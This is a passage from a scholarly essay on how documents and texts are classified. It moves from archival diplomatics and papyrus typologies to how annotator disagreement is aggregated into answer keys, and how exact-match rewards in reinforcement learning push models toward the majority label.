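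Diplomatists' own work gives reasons to take the proposal seriously. Comparing a document with an ideal form works best when people write by firm rules. Duranti concedes that modern bureaucracies have lost much of the old formality and that their documents are often hard to analyse systematically. Delmas reports that private letters often have no date, so archivists can't tell which letter answers which. A genre theorist can still ask how the people involved recognised and used such a letter, even if it follows no official model. Diplomatists, however, have exact terms for the parts of a document, the persons involved and the difference between an original and a copy.

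A defender of formal analysis could reply that diplomatists have always studied action, and that they study form mainly as evidence of action. Diplomatists also need terms whose meanings don't shift with everyday usage. Duranti (1991) complains that many people call a fax an electronic document because it arrives electronically. By that reasoning, she writes, a letter that arrives by post would be a "postal document".

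A better argument comes from the law. Camargo thinks that approaches centred on social use leave out legal norms. She quotes her colleague Heloísa Bellotto, who likes to say that one country doesn't declare war on another by telegram. Austria-Hungary did declare war on Serbia that way in 1914, but Bellotto has a point about legal form. A rule that binds a whole nation has to be a law, not a ministerial order, whatever people call it.

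Camargo also wants archival documents to keep the meaning they had when their owner accumulated them. She therefore disagrees with the linguists who treat email as a new genre. She sees email as a way to send a letter or a report, which keeps its species when emailed. The linguist Sérgio Roberto Costa, who also spoke at the seminar, was more open to the idea that a new medium can change the genre.

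The formal approach has the stronger case when a document's validity depends on its form, as with laws, contracts and court judgments, and a weaker one for notes, private letters and chat messages. Camargo's label for the land grant depends on what later owners did with it, so she too relies on more than form. An archivist could easily record both a document's form and its use, so the two approaches compete mainly when a catalogue or an answer key has room for only one.

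### A letter that authorises a payment

Suppose a Spanish mayor writes to the town treasurer in 1960, telling him to pay a builder for repairing the school roof. The letter has a date, a salutation and a signature. A clerk stamps a registration number on it, and the treasurer later adds "paid". The signed letter goes into a file with the builder's invoice and receipt. A carbon copy stays in the mayor's office with the rest of the correspondence.

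An archivist could give the signed letter any of these labels:

| What the archivist names | Label |
|---|---|
| Species | letter |
| Type, in the Brazilian sense | letter authorising a payment |
| Act, or official name if the regulations use it | payment order |
| Series | payment-order files of the town council |
| Status | original |

García Ruipérez would object to "letter" on its own, because he writes that words such as "letter" and "deed" need a second term that states the purpose. He would look for the official name first and would probably end up with "payment order". Delmas would reach the same label by looking at the action. An archivist who sorts by species would call the document a letter, which would also be defensible.

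Specific names usually work best for retrieval. Delmas describes the French state's archive at Fontainebleau, where about 800 bodies deposited their papers and indexers had begun to replace specific terms with general ones. In his rough example, a search for "invoices" in 200 kilometres of files might return 200 boxes, while a search for "accounting documents" would return 2,000. A historian studying a town's spending would likewise want "payment order", but one studying how officials addressed each other would do better with "letter".

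Retention depends more on the series than on the document type. The town may destroy its payment files some years after the audit but keep the mayor's correspondence for good. The carbon copy in the correspondence would then outlast the original in the payment files. García Ruipérez reports that Spanish regions and local authorities have studied the files of payment and receipt orders that town councils produce, and have reached different conclusions about how to classify them, which to keep and who may see them. A label that is right for retention decisions in one region may therefore be of little use in another.

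The labels "letter" and "payment order" don't much help an auditor who suspects fraud, because the same label would fit a good forgery. The auditor needs to know whether the document is the original, which Duranti defines as the first complete and effective document. The carbon copy doesn't qualify, because the treasurer could not act on it. The auditor would also check the signature, the registration number and the mayor's authority to spend the money. A fax would be harder to check because, in Duranti's analysis, the original consists of both the sheet the mayor sent and the sheet the treasurer received, and neither is sufficient evidence alone.

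Archivists who agree on every fact about this letter can still label it differently, and each label is correct for its purpose. Telling them what the label is for would resolve much of their disagreement. The cigarette company's press release is a harder case, because two people with the same purpose may still disagree about what counts as news.

### Four types for 58,000 papyri

In *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, Repushko and Chepel (2026) examined how accurately handwritten text recognition (HTR) must read Greek papyri before scholars can use the result. One test was whether small classifiers trained on a document typology could identify a text's type from its letters. They didn't use reinforcement learning, but their labels could serve equally well as an answer key for it.

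The labels came from Grammateus, a project that sorts documentary papyri by their formal structure. It has four main types, which differ in the formal relation they establish between the parties. Repushko and Chepel could use 1,776 labelled papyri:

| Type | Papyri |
|---|---|
| Epistolary Exchange | 569 |
| Objective Statement | 483 |
| Transmission of Information | 437 |
| Recording of Information | 287 |

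The main types have 25 subtypes in total, such as petitions, private letters and lists. Receipts appear under two of the main types, so an archivist who knows only that a papyrus is a receipt can't infer its main type. When Repushko and Chepel tested the subtypes, they combined all receipts into one class.

The classifiers reached a macro F1 of 0.82 for the four main types, using transcriptions from a handwriting recogniser with a median character error rate of 22%. Always choosing the most common type would score only about 0.12 on the labelled set. Form is evidently a good guide to these labels, as expected for a typology based on formal structure.

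The labelled papyri are a small and favourable selection. Grammateus describes 1,840 papyri, roughly 3% of the about 58,000 documentary texts in the collection that Repushko and Chepel used. Most of the papyri in Grammateus are complete or nearly complete. The labelled papyri have a median length of 410 letters, compared with 106 for the whole collection, which also includes literary texts. Many of the other texts are scraps that have lost the opening and closing formulas that a formal classification depends on.

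Repushko and Chepel warn that an unedited papyrus may belong to none of the four types, or may not be a document at all. Their classifiers always assign it one of the four. They write that a practical tool would need an "unknown" option, but they didn't test one.

Suppose a museum runs such a classifier on 1,000 unedited texts, 300 of which fit none of the types. Even if it labels the other 700 perfectly, 30% of its answers will be wrong. The score of 0.82 doesn't reflect errors of this kind, because every papyrus in the test had one of the four labels. Pescador would have left the type blank for those 300 texts, but a model trained with an exact-match reward on the same labels would never be rewarded for doing so.

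## How disputed judgements become one answer key

The papyrus labels came from a single project, but many answer keys combine the judgements of several people. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) describe the usual procedure. A team designs the task, writes guidelines, has two or more annotators label the same sample independently, and measures their agreement. If agreement is too low, the team revises the guidelines and tries again. Once agreement is high enough, only one annotator labels each item in the final dataset.

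Most labels in such a key therefore rest on one person's judgement. For a press release outside the trial sample, nobody will know whether a second annotator would have chosen a different category. Passonneau and Carpenter add that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to whether the sample resembles the rest of the collection.

### What each step leaves out

Some information is lost before anyone labels anything, because the list of categories limits the possible answers. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) gives the example of a popular mushroom dataset that takes its labels from a field guide. The dataset groups mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. This is sensible for deciding what to eat, but the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms were of unknown edibility, so a later user can't separate them from those known to be poisonous.

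The choice of annotators further limits the possible answers. A team of former journalists might never label a press release a news article, in which case a later vote on their labels could not select that answer.

Majority voting then discards the size of the majority. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) describes a typical split among 100 people who judge how two sentences are related: 62 say the second follows from the first, 13 say it contradicts the first, and 25 say neither. The majority label is "follows", the same as if all 100 had agreed.

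With few voters, the result also depends on who happens to vote. Suppose 60% of competent annotators would label press releases "presentation" and 40% would label them "news article". A randomly chosen panel of three would pick "news article" about 35% of the time. Similar press releases would end up under both labels, and a later user could easily mistake a stable disagreement for carelessness.

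Ties need their own rule. In AfriHate, a collection of texts in African languages, some texts had four annotators, who could split evenly between two labels. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, report that in a tie, "hate" took priority over the other labels. A moderator who worries most about missing hate speech might want this rule, but the final label doesn't show whether the annotators split evenly or all agreed.

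Many teams send disagreements to a senior expert instead. If a senior colleague had settled the differences between GINCO's two students, that person would have decided only 27% of the key, but a personal habit has the greatest effect on those disputed texts. The students' agreement coefficient would not have reflected that habit.

Högberg and colleagues criticise the assumption that an expert is either an oracle who is always right or a sensor that neutrally records facts. Radiologists disagree with one another about the same image, and sometimes with their own earlier readings. An adjudicator could preserve much of the dispute by recording the rejected label and the reason for the ruling.

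A team can also discard items on which annotators disagree. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes an image only if enough workers agreed on its label. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that this filtering wastes data and can produce worse models. Filtering also makes the test easier. If a team drops press releases because annotators disagree about them, a model could score very well on the key and still have to classify press releases in use.

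### Estimating the true label from the votes

A simple vote counts every annotator equally, even if some are much more reliable than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a way to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing the right answers. The problem came from medicine, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different things.

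The model assumes that each item has a hidden true class and each annotator has a table of error rates. The calculation starts from a rough guess, often the shares of the votes. It then alternates between estimating the true classes from the tables and estimating the tables from the classes, until the numbers stop changing. For one item, the first of these estimates is:

P(class k | votes) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(v₁ | k) × θ₂(v₂ | k) × …

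Here πₖ is the share of all items that belong to class k, and θⱼ(vⱼ | k) is the rate at which annotator j gives the label vⱼ to items of that class. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example with two classes. Applied to scanned pages, their numbers would mean that 20% of the pages are news articles and 80% are presentations, and that the annotators have these rates:

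| Annotator | News article labelled "news article" | News article labelled "presentation" | Presentation labelled "news article" | Presentation labelled "presentation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Suppose A and B label a page "news article" and C labels it "presentation". The two classes then get these values:

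- News article: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- Presentation: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

After scaling, the probability is 11% for news article and 89% for presentation, so C's single vote outweighs the other two. This is partly because presentations are more common. But even if both classes were equally common, the probability of "presentation" would still be 66%, because C rarely gives that label to a news article.

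The program now revises the tables, counting this page as 0.89 of a presentation and 0.11 of a news article. Suppose there are only four pages, whose probabilities of being presentations are 0.89, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.86, and A labelled the first two "news article". A's new rate of giving that label to presentations is (0.89 + 0.10) / (0.89 + 0.10 + 0.95 + 0.86), or about 0.35, down from 0.40. The program then uses the new tables to estimate the classes again.

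Dawid–Skene can use information from imperfect annotators. With two classes, an annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, while one who labels at random has no influence. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method in a simulation where annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three annotators per item, Dawid–Skene recovered the true class 88.1% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote.

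### When there is no single truth, or a shared mistake

In a simulation, every item has a true class because the programmer assigned it one. The model assumes that a press release also has one true class, even when competent people would classify it differently. A result of 50% for each label would mean that the two are equally likely to be the right one, because the model can't represent both as defensible.

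Kohli tested this assumption on two datasets in which many people had judged whether content was safe. In one of them, each item had more than 100 raters. Dawid–Skene gave a single class a probability above 99% on 98% of the items. To do so, it had to estimate that raters recognised truly safe items 50–61% of the time, which is close to guessing. Kohli concludes that the model counts legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

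The estimates also hid which items people disagreed about. With 20 raters per item, the uncertainty in the simple vote shares correlated at 0.79 with the disagreement among all raters, compared with only 0.27 for the Dawid–Skene labels. Kohli acknowledges that this comparison penalises the model for doing what Dawid and Skene designed it to do. Someone who believes that every item is either safe or unsafe could reasonably prefer the model's labels.

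The model also assumes that annotators err independently given the true class. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time and the two classes are equally common. If all three choose the same label, the model gives that label a probability of 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%, of being correct. But if all three were following the same sentence in the guidelines, the second and third votes would add no information, and the probability should stay at 80%.

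Annotators can share errors even without shared training. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project to mark names in text, where annotators tended to miss the same difficult names. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies language models that act as judges and may share training data. In one example with three judges, a method that assumes the judges err independently gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it uses each judge's exact error rates. The paper also proves that adding judges doesn't always help, even if each is better than chance.

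Shared errors also distort the estimates of who is reliable. Torrance (1994) examined this problem in medicine in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*. If two fairly accurate tests tend to fail on the same patients and a less accurate third test fails independently, the first two can look better than they are and the third worse. An annotator who learned to classify press releases somewhere else could likewise look less reliable than they are. The model would count their different labels as errors and give their votes less weight, possibly on other pages too.

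This is a serious problem for answer keys, because teams train annotators on common guidelines to make them agree. If the whole team files press releases under presentation, Dawid–Skene will assign that label a high probability of being correct. Balasubramanian and colleagues' method allows for dependence between judges and improved results on three real tasks, but it still assumes one true label per item.

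### Keeping the disagreement

Plank uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between the labels people give when using their best judgement. She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that only one side can be right. Her definition excludes slips of attention, though she admits that researchers still struggle to tell slips from genuine variation. She cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

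She advises publishing every annotator's labels. This seems clearly right where privacy allows it, since readers can still calculate the majority from the separate votes, which they couldn't recover from the majority alone. The separate votes also let researchers train a model on label distributions instead of single labels.

In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) try to separate the reasons why judgements vary. Ambiguous texts lack information that the reader needs, while polyphonic texts are clear but allow several valid judgements. "I hate boomers" is polyphonic because everyone understands it but people disagree about whether an age group can be a target of hate speech. After examining 64 papers, Khurana and colleagues concluded that researchers had largely neglected this distinction.

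The cigarette company's press release looks polyphonic too, but it also resembles another of their examples. In "Berlin decided …", annotators may mark Berlin as a place or as an organisation if the guidelines don't cover cities that stand for governments. A rule would settle that case, and press releases just as easily. But we can't tell from the votes alone whether a rule for press releases would fill a gap in the instructions or suppress a reasonable view.

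Belay and colleagues look for shared views by grouping annotators who tend to agree. They calculate agreement for each pair of annotators, usually with Cohen's kappa, and sort the annotators into a few clusters. Each cluster then gets its own label for each text. For example, eleven annotators who labelled sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin texts formed clusters of three, three and five. On most of the 15 datasets where the researchers formed clusters, a group of models trained on the separate clusters scored higher than one model trained on majority labels.

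Some of these gains are probably smaller than they look. On the Nigerian Pidgin texts, the model trained on majority labels had a macro F1 of 0.24, which rose to 0.51. But 55% of those texts were negative, so labelling every text negative would also have scored about 0.24. The majority-label model had apparently learned very little, so it was a weak baseline. Belay and colleagues also scored every method against the majority label, so their results don't show how well the clusters preserve minority views.

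Clusters also don't show why their members agree. Annotators who trained in the same office may form a cluster as readily as annotators who share a considered view. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) offer several ways to group individual annotations instead of whole people, including by the annotators' reasons. For press releases, grouping by reason could separate annotations justified by "it is laid out like a news story" from those justified by "the company wrote it to promote a product". Written reasons take more work to collect, but they are much better evidence of a considered view than agreement alone.

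### Discovered and stipulated categories

Whether an answer key should keep such disagreements depends partly on what makes its labels correct. Some categories are discovered, meaning that something other than the labellers' opinions determines the correct label. Two doctors may disagree about whether a patient has an infection, but a later laboratory test can show who was right. Dawid and Skene's assumption that there is a hidden true label makes sense in such cases, though the doctors may still make the same mistakes.

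Högberg and colleagues would object that people construct every ground truth, even those that seem factual. They describe a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars in which a crater counted as fresh only if there were images of the spot from before and after the impact. Some new craters probably failed this test because nobody had an earlier image, which is a good reason to document how people made the labels. But the date a crater formed does not depend on how people labelled it, and an earlier photograph could correct the label.

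Other categories are stipulated, meaning that someone has the authority to decide what belongs in them. Meta's rule-writers, for example, decide what violates its moderation rules. A reviewer may have good reasons to think a ruling unwise, but a model that learns the ruling has still learned the category correctly. It would be a mistake to present that model as a general hate speech detector, though, because Meta has no authority over what "hate speech" means elsewhere.

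Even an official definition may leave many cases open. The American Society of Anesthesiologists has a standard set of classes for patients' physical condition. *ASA physical status classifications*, a study of how consistently anaesthetists applied them, found wide ranges of answers for four patients. Age, obesity, anaemia and an earlier heart attack were sources of disagreement. To get a single right answer for each patient, the society would also need someone to rule on the difficult ones.

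In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that people affected by an AI system should have a say in which labels it uses and where those labels come from. They also distinguish voting methods designed to find an existing truth from those designed to reach a fair compromise between legitimate views. The case for giving affected people a say is strong for moderation rules, but few people would want a vote on whether a patient has an infection.

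### Where genres and document types belong

Rules clearly define some document types. If Spanish regulations define a payment order, an archivist can look up what counts as one. But a document type named in law isn't necessarily a genre, as Miller's judgement on Environmental Impact Statements suggests.

On Miller's view, genres depend on what a community recognises, which researchers can try to discover. The anthropological study *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) provides a model. It estimates a culture's "correct" answers together with how much each informant knows about the culture. The calculation resembles Dawid and Skene's, but here the truth is what members of a culture share, so the method works only if the informants belong to one culture. If some annotators learned to sort by form and others by purpose, there may be no single set of answers to find.

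A historian could probably discover whether journalists in the 1960s regarded press releases as a separate genre, but the tobacco collection has no category for press releases. Those journalists may never have had to decide whether a press release was closer to a news article or a presentation. There may then be no answer to find in their practice, in which case whoever builds the answer key has to stipulate one.

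The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that some disputes about categories never end, even though all sides argue sensibly. In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), he gave art, democracy and social justice as examples. Such a concept describes a valued achievement with several parts, and people disagree about which parts matter most. Each side knows that others reject its use of the word, but Gallie thought they were still arguing about the same concept because they all accepted the authority of the same original example.

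"News" fits this account fairly well. An editor who refuses to call a press release news may be defending independent reporting, while someone who accepts it may care more about whether the information is new and important. Both would probably accept a reporter's story about a warehouse fire as news. "Memo" fits badly, because calling a page a memo doesn't praise it. People disagree about memos mainly because the form has changed over time and has unclear boundaries, and an office can easily settle the matter with a rule.

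Genres therefore don't all belong on one side of the distinction, and scholars can disagree about where a particular one falls. An archivist who follows official names could reply to Gallie that a catalogue needs a fixed meaning even for "news", which its owner may choose. That choice would settle how to file the press release, but it wouldn't show that an annotator who chose another label had misunderstood what news is.

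## What an exact-match reward teaches the model

If the builder of an answer key doesn't settle the dispute about press releases with a rule, similar pages keep different labels. An exact-match reward then trains the model to give all these pages the most common label, even though nobody decided that the other labels were wrong.

### Why the most common label wins

Suppose 55% of competent annotators would call a page like the cigarette company's press release a presentation, 35% a news article and 10% an advertisement. One annotator, picked at random, labels each such page, and nothing on the page reveals who it was. Write q(y) for the share of annotators who choose category y, and p(y) for the probability that the policy answers y. The expected reward is the probability that the policy's answer matches the stored label:

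Σ p(y) q(y) = 0.55 × p(presentation) + 0.35 × p(news article) + 0.10 × p(advertisement)

This is a weighted average of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, with the policy's probabilities as the weights. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the best policy answers "presentation" every time and earns 0.55. A policy that copied the annotators' proportions would earn only 0.55² + 0.35² + 0.10² = 0.435. Moving one percentage point of probability from "news article" to "presentation" always adds 0.002 to the expected reward, which keeps rising until the probability of "presentation" reaches 100%.

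Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the same holds for any reward with a single highest-scoring answer. If two answers tie for the highest score, every mixture of them earns the same expected reward. If annotators were split exactly 50–50, the expected reward would favour neither label, and chance differences in training would probably determine which one the model ended up giving.

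Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce stored answers, has a different optimum. It usually minimises the cross-entropy:

−Σ q(y) log p(y)

This loss grows quickly when the model gives a low probability to a label that annotators use. It is lowest when p equals q, at about 0.93 in the press release example. A model that put 98% on "presentation" and 1% on each of the others would have a loss of about 2.08, and one that gave zero probability to "news article" would have an infinite loss. According to *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), the probabilities of a well-calibrated model after supervised fine-tuning follow the frequencies in its training data, while reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the answers with the highest reward.

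Supervised fine-tuning has this advantage only if the key includes the minority labels. If a team takes a majority vote on every page, the key will list nearly all the press releases as presentations, and both methods will teach the model to answer "presentation". A model that trains for too long on a small key can also memorise each page's label instead of learning the proportions.

GRPO doesn't follow the expected reward exactly, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that, in groups of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, this division changes the relative weight of different groups by a factor of at most 1.51. In the example, "presentation" is 1.57 times as common as "news article", so training still favors it. With three or more labels in a near tie, the division could be enough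 to preserve a mixture of labels.

Li and colleagues also studied a training method that draws one human answer at random. Their data come from Reddit users who ask for films, books or music. A request for films gets replies from 5.3 people on average, and an existing version of GRPO picks one reply and rewards the model for naming the titles in it. The expected reward for a title is then the share of repliers who named it, as in the formula above. But individual rewards were very noisy. In one model, the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages, and 55% of the comparisons between eight lists produced no signal. Unlike a document classifier, which has to pick one category, a model that lists twenty titles can at least satisfy several people at once.

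### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training methods subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The quantity to maximise becomes:

Σ p(y) q(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p_ref(y))

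At the maximum, a small increase in any p(y) must change this quantity by the same amount, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. That gives log p(y) = log p_ref(y) + q(y)/β + a constant, and therefore:

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(q(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation for any reward, and Dymetman proves that no other policy does as well. For the press release, suppose that the model at first prefers "news article":

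| Policy | Presentation | News article | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.003 |
| Best policy, β = 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |

A strong penalty keeps the model close to where it started, and a weak one lets it move almost entirely to the most common label. Intermediate values preserve some variety, but that variety is a blend of the model's old preferences and the most common label. In this example, no value of β reproduces the annotators' shares. A β of about 0.175 matches their ratio of "presentation" to "news article" but leaves "advertisement" below 2%.

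*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best option once the gap between the best and second-best reward is large enough compared with β. The gap in the example is 0.20, so a β of 0.05 is small enough.

The exact figures would differ under GRPO, which standardises the rewards before it applies the penalty. Many developers leave the penalty out. Liu and colleagues set β to zero in their moderation experiments at Meta because the models consistently performed better without the penalty.

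### Training on labels that people dispute

In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when GRPO trains a model on majority labels that hide a dispute. They used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. A hundred people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The model assigned a probability to each answer, and its reward was the probability it gave the majority answer. This reward differs slightly from an exact-match reward, but it is also linear, and the model earns the most by giving the majority label 100%.

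Training raised the model's accuracy at picking the majority label from 0.603 to 0.699, but it also moved the model's probabilities further from the shares of annotators who chose each label. The Jensen–Shannon distance between them, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, rose from 0.375 to 0.477. The match worsened most on the pairs that annotators disputed most. Wu and colleagues also measured overlap with the human distribution on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The trained model scored 0.970 on the least disputed pairs, but on the most disputed pairs its score fell to 0.693, from 0.844 before training.

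Two collections of emotion labels gave the opposite result. With the same reward, the distance fell from 0.640 to 0.580 on one and from 0.681 to 0.542 on the other. The untrained model's guesses were so far from people's judgements that moving towards the majority label brought them closer. Majority-label training therefore does the most harm to a model that already predicts fairly well how people disagree. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment once, on one model with 7 billion parameters, so small differences could be due to chance. The ChaosNLI result still fits the derivation well.

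Confidence also rises on tasks whose answers nobody disputes. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training on mathematics problems raised a model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model was highly confident even in wrong answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on tasks that included content moderation. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the model overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning produced much better-calibrated probabilities.

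That work also identifies a cause other than the reward. Before training, the model gave similarly extreme probabilities to its final answers across its sampled rollouts. GRPO can only reinforce what the policy produces, and the policy produced hardly any answers with suitably moderate probabilities.

### How well reasoning models predict disagreement

A model can give one answer and still predict that people would answer differently. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* by asking models what share of annotators would choose a label. They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which they class as RLVR models, with counterparts trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model built from people's preferences. Each pair shared a base model.

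Ni and colleagues' 60 settings combined three ways of reasoning, five model sizes, prompts with and without examples, and two ways of obtaining the predicted shares. The five datasets covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions. From each dataset, they selected 200 items on which at least two annotators rejected the majority label and the minority made up between a third and a half.

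On these high-disagreement items, the RLVR models matched the human label distribution better than their RLHF counterparts in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, where annotators agreed more often, the RLVR models matched it better in 62%. Their weakness seems limited to items that annotators disagree about.

Reasoning itself doesn't explain this, because RLHF models did better on the high-disagreement items in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned step by step before answering. Ni and colleagues read the reasoning on 40 items where DeepSeek-R1, an RLVR model, and its RLHF counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of these cases, the RLVR model's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the RLHF model's reasoning took people's different backgrounds into account. Ni and colleagues suggest that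 training on mathematics and code, which have definite answers, may encourage RLVR models to reason this way.

The averages behind the 18% are less one-sided. When the prompt contained no examples, the RLVR models came closer to the human shares on four of the five datasets than RLHF models that answered directly, but did worse on all five than RLHF models that reasoned step by step. The comparison is stronger evidence that RLVR models fail to gain the benefit that reasoning can bring than that they can't represent disagreement.

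Released models also provide only limited evidence about training. Several models in the series were distilled, meaning their developers trained them to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers instead of giving them their own reinforcement learning. Ni and colleagues didn't train any of these models on disputed labels, so their results show how habits from other tasks carry over to disputed ones. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, measured the effect of the reward directly.

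Ni and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a much smaller language model, to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. It beat the best large model on the high-disagreement items in four of the five datasets. They trained it to minimise squared error, which, like cross-entropy, is lowest when the prediction equals the annotators' share.

### Which items produce the updates

The formula for expected reward describes where training ends, but some pages contribute more than others along the way. Let s be the pass rate on a page. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that GRPO gives a rewarded rollout an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and an unrewarded one −√(s/(1 − s)), so rare successes and rare failures get the advantages that are largest in magnitude. At a pass rate of 25%, these formulas give the same advantages as in the first example with the press release.

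However, a group of eight often contains no rare successes or failures, and then it gives no signal. The chance that it does give one is 1 − s⁸ − (1 − s)⁸. The table also gives the average value of Bay and Yearick's factor, which scales the whole update:

| Pass rate | Chance that a group of eight gives a signal | Average scale of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.38 |
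| 90% | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Low pass rates mirror high ones, so an item with a pass rate of 1% also gives a signal only 8% of the time.

This pattern makes it hard for a minority label to recover. Once the policy answers "presentation" 99% of the time, the pass rate on a press release stored as a news article is 1% or less, and at least 92% of the groups for such pages produce no update. The minority labels are still in the key but have almost no influence on the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from this kind of training, warns that useful items become fewer as a model improves. It recommends recording the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the usual measurements still look fine.

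GRPO's updates therefore concentrate on items for which the model gives mixed answers. In a disputed category, these are probably often the borderline items, but that is an inference. The model may also give mixed answers because a scan is hard to read, and it may answer consistently on a page that experts disagree about.

### Are uncertain items the disputed ones?

The best evidence for the inference comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The paper uses yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts each. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts with the same instructions. The paper scores disagreement among the models from 0 (all 13 agree) to 0.5 (an even split). In the seven studies where the researchers agreed more, the models' disagreement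 averaged 0.075 on texts the researchers labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts where the researchers disagreed. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

Disagreement between models differs from variation between the rollouts of one model, but Nakamura and colleagues report that repeated runs of a single model can also help identify ambiguous texts, though some models are more informative than others. For most models, small prompt changes also altered the answers more often on texts the researchers had disagreed on. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites similar work in which disagreement in models' labels only partly matched disagreement in people's, to a degree that varied by model.

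When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement between the researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. Uncertain items thus seem to include both texts that a clearer rule would settle and texts that careful people would still dispute. None of these studies followed a model through training, during which its uncertain items would change.

Developers often deliberately concentrate training on such items. According to *DE-Venus* (2026), they commonly sample several answers to each question and keep the questions with an intermediate pass rate. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a filter that drops questions a strong model always fails, because such questions are often ambiguous or mislabeled. This is a sensible way to remove errors from mathematics questions. With press releases,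 it would also remove pages whose stored label is a defensible minority view, if the strong model never gives that answer, and it would keep the pages on which the model gives varying answers.

The exact choice of filter may matter less than expected. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compared two similar rules for deciding which questions were too difficult. One removed about 5% of the usable training signal and the other about 28%, yet the resulting models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. With only five training runs for each rule, the experiment was too small to show that the difference was zero.

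Liu and colleagues tested a filter on real moderation labels. They had a model answer each of 677 examples six times and selected the 61 where its answers conflicted. Training on those 61 alone gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. Training only on the examples the model always got right gave 0.79. The published subset sizes don't quite add up, but the main comparison doesn't depend on them.

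About 9% of the labels were thus as useful as the whole set. Liu and colleagues don't report whether human reviewers disagreed about those posts, so the last step of the inference is untested even here. If they did, a few dozen contestable decisions would have determined most of what the model learned. That would be acceptable at Meta, but less so in the tobacco collection, where nobody has the authority that Meta's rule-writers have.

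### What Meta's moderation models learned

Labels are slow to produce at Meta. After the rule-writers set the standard, they need a couple of months to train expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. Liu and colleagues therefore wanted to know how few labels reinforcement learning needs.

Models trained only by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (661 for one task, 200 for another) often matched or beat models that had supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning was 10 times as data-efficient as supervised fine-tuning, and up to 100 times when they trained on only 61 examples. Part of the gain may come from the labels, because they chose high-quality examples for reinforcement learning and sampled them the same way as the examples that define the correct answers.

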